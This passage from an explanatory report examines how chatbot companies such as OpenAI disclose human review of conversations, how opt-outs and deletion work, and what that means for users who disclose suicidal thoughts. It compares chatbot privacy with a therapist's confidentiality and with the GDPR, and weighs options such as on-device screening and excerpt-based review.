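Constantin reports that when 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. By June 2026, OpenAI had already disclosed in its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* that staff and service providers might access conversations to improve models. But in August, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, where a worried user might look first, described training on conversations without mentioning human readers. Two users have since filed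 a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Other companies besides OpenAI use human readers. Constantin reports that Anthropic has people read the chats of users who turn on a setting, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

### What opting out does

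ChatGPT shares conversations for model improvement by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. A user can turn this off for new conversations under "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If the user later gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Someone who rates a comforting reply may not realise this.

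People may still read a user's content after the user opts out. OpenAI lists three other reasons its staff or service providers may do so: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a problem, and to handle legal matters. The safety features that use earlier context also stay on when a user turns off ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already removed identifying details and separated the chats from the user's account. That separation protects the user from being recognised, but they may then be unable to withdraw what they wrote.

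### Trusting the companion but not the company

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adult users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI in early 2025. They distinguish privacy from the conversational partner from privacy from the company that stores the data. A friend on a messaging app is separate from that company, but a companion belongs to it, so whatever a user tells the companion also goes to the company.

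The participants still often treated them differently. One felt that Replika offered more privacy than a person because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Another was more worried about the company than the technology. Some trusted the provider to act responsibly, and others had given up worrying. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much, because they did not want the companion to forget them.

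Most of these users protected themselves more by hiding who they were than by hiding how they felt. They used false names or separate email addresses and withheld photos. This is sensible if the main danger is a data leak, but it conflicts with some of the safeguards described earlier. Chinese companion apps that demand an identity number and an emergency contact take away the user's anonymity before any danger has arisen. A memory summary can remove it more gradually by combining details that seemed harmless when the user mentioned them months apart.

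The researchers recruited a small sample through Reddit and a research platform. The people most anxious about privacy may have declined to be interviewed. The interviews took place more than a year before the Project Lily report, so they do not show how users reacted to it.

### Does known monitoring make people say less?

There is good evidence that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what a professional will do. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey about disclosing such thoughts to mental health professionals, 133 young people (25.9%) said they kept quiet because of concern about confidentiality, and about 16% said they expected the thoughts to go away.

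Uncertainty about what a listener will do can be enough to stop someone from speaking openly. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* quotes a student who was studying away from home, did not know the state's reporting laws, and hesitated to be honest with a new counsellor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". A clear explanation might have helped the student speak, or given them a firm reason not to.

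It is less certain that the same happens with chatbots. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (2019) cites one study in which people reported mental health symptoms more openly to an AI than to a human listener, and another in which people were more reluctant to disclose matters such as binge drinking. *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* argues that a greater sense of confidentiality could encourage people to disclose suicidal thoughts to an AI, but it collected workers' opinions and did not measure what users disclosed.

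None of this shows how many chatbot users would stop talking if they knew about monitoring, and the Sona study could not measure that either. A randomised trial of different notices should test scanning, human reading and calls to relatives separately, since a person who tolerates scanning may still stop talking if the chatbot's operator might call their relatives.

### How a therapist's duties differ

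Law and professional ethics protect what a patient says in therapy. A clinician who shares identifiable information without authority can face a fine, the loss of their licence or prison, according to *Key Considerations*. Therapists may still break confidence when a patient is in serious danger, and mandatory reporting laws sometimes require them to.

A general chatbot company usually has no professional duty to its users comparable to a therapist's. OpenAI promises to restrict access to people who need it, log that access, train staff in privacy and bind service providers to confidentiality. These are real limits, but the company chose most of them and can revise its policy. It can also use conversations for more purposes than a therapist can. A therapist might discuss a case with a supervisor to treat the patient better, but a patient would not expect hundreds of contractors to grade the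 therapist's phrasing from transcripts.

Patients do not expect a therapist to recall every sentence years later, but a chatbot company can also store, search and copy their conversations indefinitely. A breach of those records could therefore expose far more than a breach of one clinician's notes.

Therapy and chatbot conversations are most alike in their exceptions to privacy. A chatbot could explain these exceptions at the start, as a therapist can, instead of leaving them to a help page.

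### European data protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data whether software or a person reads it. The company that decides why and how to use the data, known as the controller, needs a legal basis to do so, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. It must tell people what it does with their data, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than its purpose requires.

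The GDPR gives stronger protection to information about health and sex life. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it may not cover the user in Case A, who can consent but refuses. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. This is a legal as well as a practical reason to have a person check a flag before the company contacts a relative.

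A company cannot avoid its duty to inform users by hiding their names from contractors. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty applies when the controller collects the data, whether or not a later recipient can identify anyone, as Constantin explains. The ruling does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, because OpenAI's help pages mentioned human access. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that notice was clear enough.

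Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, including €9 million for using data without an adequate legal basis. But the Court of Rome annulled the order in March 2026 because of a dispute over jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. The case therefore sets no precedent for or against reading users' conversations.

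### Ways to limit exposure

Software on the user's own device could keep the long record and send nothing unless it found a problem. This would suit Case C best, because the widowed adult could see the record, switch it off or set a goal for it to track. The company would still receive each message if the chatbot ran on its servers, but would not have to store months of them. However, software on the device would be less accurate. Privacy Filter is small enough to run locally, but it finds details such as phone numbers, which is easier than judging danger. In Byun and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, a small language model did much worse than the large ones. The company also could not sample unflagged conversations to learn what the software had missed.

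Deleting conversations soon after they take place reduces what a leak or a curious employee can reveal. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. A 30-day limit would leave enough time to review the plan in Case A. In Case C, it would delete the conversations from the months when the person still talked about their friends, so the software couldn't compare them with recent ones. Keeping a summary would allow some comparison, but once the original conversations are deleted, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the summary is right.

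A company can also show reviewers only an excerpt. In Case B, an excerpt without the opening of the ghost story could look like a suicide plan.

In the earlier example of a million users, reviewers who saw the full context dismissed 90% of the 6,460 false flags and passed on about 650. Suppose that reviewers who see only an excerpt dismiss 70% of the false flags and still recognise 90% of the real cases. They would pass on about 1,940 false flags, and the share of passed-on cases that are real would fall from 68% to 41%. Under the same invented values, that share must be at least 49% to justify a message to a relative. If the company sent the messages anyway, reviewers would see less of users' conversations, but the company would mistakenly alert the families of about 1,290 more people.

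A better arrangement is to show the reviewer an excerpt first and let them open more of the conversation if the excerpt is unclear, recording a reason each time. This takes longer, and a hurried reviewer may judge an unclear excerpt without opening more, so a company should check dismissed cases as well as those in which reviewers opened more.

Reviewers rarely need to know who someone is to judge whether they are in danger, so the service can hide the name and account details until a reviewer decides that someone should make contact. But masking details within the conversation can hide the danger. Privacy Filter replaces private dates with a placeholder, so a reviewer might learn that the user in Case A has a plan without learning that it is for this week. Hiding names could make it hard to tell whether the sister the user fears is also their trusted contact. A filter for crisis review should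 keep days and relationships visible, even if one for model evaluation removes them.

A ban on using risk signals for marketing would not weaken detection. OpenAI says it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising. A ban should also cover a company's own sales, since a companion app that could tell which users were loneliest at a given moment could offer them a subscription then. To make the ban effective, a company could store risk flags where its marketing staff and sales software cannot reach them, and let an outside auditor inspect the access logs.
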